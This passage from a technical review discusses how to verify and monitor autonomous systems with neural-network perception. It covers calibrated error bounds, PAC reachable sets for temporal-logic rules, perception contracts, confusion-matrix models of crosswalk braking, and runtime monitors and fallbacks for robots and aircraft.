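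Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images in the Mountain Car test as a distribution shift. The network had not trained on blurred images, but the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. The guarantee therefore allows calibration data to differ from training data, but not from deployment data. They also report splitting the starting range, which is 0.1 wide, into 200 parts of width 0.0001. Those parts would cover only a fifth of the range, so the width is probably a misprint for 0.0005.

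The racing car's left-or-right controller creates so many branches that the team had to merge similar ones. A limit of 25 branches per step cut verification to 49 hours, but the proven distance from the walls fell to 9 cm. According to the text, this distance does not improve beyond 50 branches, but in the published results it rises from 19.92 cm at 50 branches to 20.95 cm at 100.

### Checking rules on learned reachable sets

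Geng and colleagues need a motion model. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, instead learn the reachable sets from example runs and then evaluate signal temporal logic rules on them. Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC):

P( at least a share 1 − ε of new runs stays inside the sets ) ≥ 1 − β

The outer probability is over the choice of test runs. Conformal prediction averages over the calibration data, whereas β limits the risk that an unusually favourable sample of runs makes the sets look better than they are.

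In the experiments, the team fits an ellipsoid around the states of 1,500 runs at each time step. It then counts how many of another 1,500 runs leave the ellipsoids and uses this count to compute ε for β = 10⁻⁹. Even if no run left them, ε would be about 1.4%, because (1 − 0.014)¹⁵⁰⁰ is roughly 10⁻⁹.

To check a rule, pacSTL finds the smallest and largest value of each predicate over each ellipsoid, then combines these bounds using interval semantics. The resulting interval contains the robustness of every run that stays inside the ellipsoids. It therefore holds for at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs, regardless of the length of the rule's horizon or how the disturbances depend on one another.

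One test simulated a quadrotor for five seconds. The rule required it to stay below 1.5 m, to be above 0.85 m within the first second and remain above that height, and to keep either its speed or its rotation rate low at every moment. The team compared pacSTL with a method that calibrates the rule's robustness directly.

| Method | Robustness interval | ε | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
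| pacSTL | 0.0350 to 0.1305 | 9.1% | 0.4 s |
| Direct | 0.0631 to 0.1195 | 2.2% | 6.6 s |

Both intervals are positive, so both methods certify the rule. The direct method gives a narrower interval and a stronger guarantee. Its running time includes 6.1 s to simulate runs that engineers could reuse for another rule. The advantage of pacSTL is that one guarantee covers any number of rules at once. It is also very conservative here. In a further 150,000 simulated runs, the robustness never left its interval, although the guarantee allows up to 9.1% of runs to do so.

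The experiments contain no perception network. The uncertainty comes from starting states and disturbances, whose distribution must stay the same in deployment. To cover perception errors, engineers would have to learn the sets from runs with the network in the control loop.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also work backwards from a safety rule to the largest error that the controller can tolerate. This gives a perception contract, which guarantees that the controller keeps the system safe as long as the network's error stays within that limit.

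For the robot, the next clearance is 0.5·d + 1.5 − 0.5·v. It is at least 2 m exactly when

v ≤ d − 1

The controller therefore tolerates an overestimate of 4 m when the pedestrian is 5 m away, but only 1 m when the pedestrian is 2 m away. Underestimates cannot break this rule, because they only keep the robot further back. If the robot starts at least 2 m away and every error meets the contract, the robot always stays at least 2 m away. The contract limits each error separately, so errors within the limit are acceptable whether they come from a persistent offset or independent noise.

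To check the network, engineers can record runs with the controller in use and count those in which any frame breaks the contract. Missed objects count as violations too, because they can make the reported clearance far too large. If none of 300 independent runs has a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs would have one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

### Models built from a confusion matrix

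When the controller depends on labels instead of distances, engineers can use error rates in their calculations. A confusion matrix records how often a detector gives each label to each class of object. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter based partly on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021 and 2023), uses one to model a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise.

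The model is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. At each step, the matrix gives the probability of each possible label, and the controller's response to the label determines the car's next position and speed. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the car obeys the rule.

The chapter uses the results of PointPillars, a detector for laser scans, on the nuScenes driving data. Of 2,907 pedestrians within 10 m, it labelled 1,849 (63.6%) correctly, classified 56 as other obstacles and missed 1,002. The table gives the probability that a car with two steps left before the crosswalk stops in time if it has to brake at both steps, and if braking at either one is enough.

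| What the car needs | New detection error at each step | Same error at both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at both steps | 0.405 | 0.636 |
| Detection at either step | 0.868 | 0.636 |

Badithela and colleagues assume that detections at each step are independent. This underestimates the chance of success when the car must detect the pedestrian at every step, and overestimates it when one detection is enough. Their model also assumes the pedestrian stands still and the system knows each object's exact location. It leaves out tracking, which could keep a pedestrian in the system's memory after a missed frame.

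The calculated probability also depends on what counts as a correct detection. It may be enough to detect that someone is ahead, without counting the people. Within 10 m, when pedestrians were the only objects present, the detector reported only pedestrians in 71.7% of cases. But this measure can count a result as correct when the detector found someone beside the car and missed the person in front. Evaluating small patches around the car separately lowered the rate to 64.6%.

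The same model can produce a contract for the detector. In one example, the required probability of correct behaviour when a pedestrian is present is 0.99·(1 − 0.1·d), where d is the initial distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. For a correct-detection rate T of at least 0.6, the team estimated that the controller behaves correctly with probability at least 1.58·T − 0.622. Combining the two gives

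T ≥ 1.02 − 0.063·d

The detector therefore needs a rate of about 96% at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. If a unit is a metre, a detector with a rate of 63.6% would meet the contract only from about 6.1 m, where the required probability of correct behaviour is 0.39, falling to zero at 10 m. The contract also assumes that detections are independent, and the team fitted the controller's lower bound to sampled cases instead of proving it.

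### Checking design assumptions during operation

A monitor can test some of these assumptions while the system runs. The robot's analysis assumed errors of at most 0.3 m and a pedestrian who stands still. Suppose the estimated clearance rises from 4.0 to 4.4 m while the wheel sensors show that the robot has moved 0.5 m closer. If the pedestrian stood still, the errors in the two estimates differ by 0.9 m. Errors within the bound can differ by at most 0.6 m, so either an error exceeded the bound or the pedestrian moved. Passing this check does not prove that the errors are within the bound, because two equal errors of 1 m would also pass.

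When no recorded run enters a region, Geng and colleagues have no errors to calibrate there, so they merge it with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. If the system enters such a region during operation, it is relying on a bound that may have little or no data behind it. A monitor can also report this, although it must allow for error in the estimated position.

Yamaguchi and colleagues use a simulated Toyota service robot to test a rule about the robot's perception. The rule requires the error in each position estimate to fall below 0.1 m at least once every five seconds. The simulator can check this because it has the true positions, but a real robot would need another accurate sensor. Even with that sensor, the robot could travel 1.1 m at its top speed of 0.22 m/s before a persistent error triggered the alarm.

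### Acting on an unknown verdict

*A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, describes the aviation standard ASTM F3269-21, in which the system switches to a recovery function, verified to an accepted level of rigour, when a monitor raises an alarm. With learned perception, the designer also has to decide what happens when the monitor's verdict is unknown.

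The fallback must start early enough to work. A robot that moves at 1.6 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.32 m before braking and another 0.64 m before it stops. To keep 2 m from a standing pedestrian, it has to start the fallback while the lower bound on clearance is still at least 2.96 m. An aircraft may be unable to stop, so Schirmer and colleagues suggest monitoring whether a fallback remains available. Their examples require an emergency landing site within one kilometre and enough battery for at least two contingency plans.

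Krasowski and colleagues compare two responses to an unknown verdict in a simulated encounter between two ships. Their rule describes a developing collision, so positive robustness means danger. One policy starts to evade as soon as the upper bound of the robustness interval becomes positive, which treats an unknown verdict as dangerous. The other waits until the whole interval is positive. In the four runs they show, the cautious policy did not lengthen the trip, taking 142 time steps compared with 147 for the other. Computing each verdict took 82 ms on average.

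Caution is more disruptive when unknown verdicts are frequent. Under the whole-episode guarantee, Hoxha and colleagues' semantic monitor certified that a 17-frame rule held at only 36.5% of moments at the crossing, although the rule practically always held. A robot that stopped at every unknown verdict would be in its fallback mode for almost two-thirds of those moments. Waiting for five unknown verdicts in a row would avoid some stops, but at ten frames per second and 1.6 m/s the robot would travel up to 0.8 m while it waited. Slowing down is often a better first response, because it shortens the stopping distance while the system collects more images.

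The fallback also affects the statistical guarantee. Geng and colleagues calibrate on runs with a fixed controller. Braking in response to a verdict changes the images the robot receives, so the calibration runs need to include the monitor and its fallback.

### Monitoring tools in use

Yamaguchi and colleagues' library, RTAMT, connects to the Robot Operating System and to Simulink, a program for modelling control systems. Its slowest version needs only about 0.5 ms per sample. On the simulated service robot, the team deliberately made the path planner fail. The monitor reported a violation of the planner's rule before a violation of the collision rule, and this order pointed to the planner as the cause. The team also used RTAMT to search for failures in a simulated aircraft elevator control system.

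Schirmer and colleagues describe uses closer to real machines. A monitor called R2U2 was first intended for NASA's Swift, an unmanned electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. One of the monitor's rules requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command.

| Tool | System | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| RTAMT | Toyota service robot | simulation with an injected fault |
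| RTAMT | aircraft elevator control | simulation |
| R2U2 | NASA Swift aircraft | monitor designed for the aircraft |
| R2U2 | Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot | hardware monitor reading sensor values from the control bus |
| R2U2 | Lunar Gateway space station | workflow for validating and deploying the monitor |
| RTLola | unmanned aircraft | study of rules for safe operation |

RTLola, a real-time stream language like RLola, replaced hand-written monitoring code in that study. It can limit the monitor's memory in advance and translate a rule into software or a circuit design. For geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area, Schirmer and colleagues link to a video of flight tests but do not state that RTLola ran on board. They report no test in which any of these monitors allowed for a neural network's error. They also list the lack of an industrial tool as a disadvantage of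 formal monitoring languages.

Their paper shows how easily errors enter hand-written monitors. One example checks whether an aircraft gains altitude over three successive readings within a second of a command to climb. The code overwrites its record of success with every new reading, so it raises a false alarm if the aircraft climbs and then levels off within that second. Formal rules can contain mistakes too. The printed formula requiring an emergency landing site within one kilometre uses a limit of 200 m, so it would raise a false alarm when the nearest site is 500 m away.
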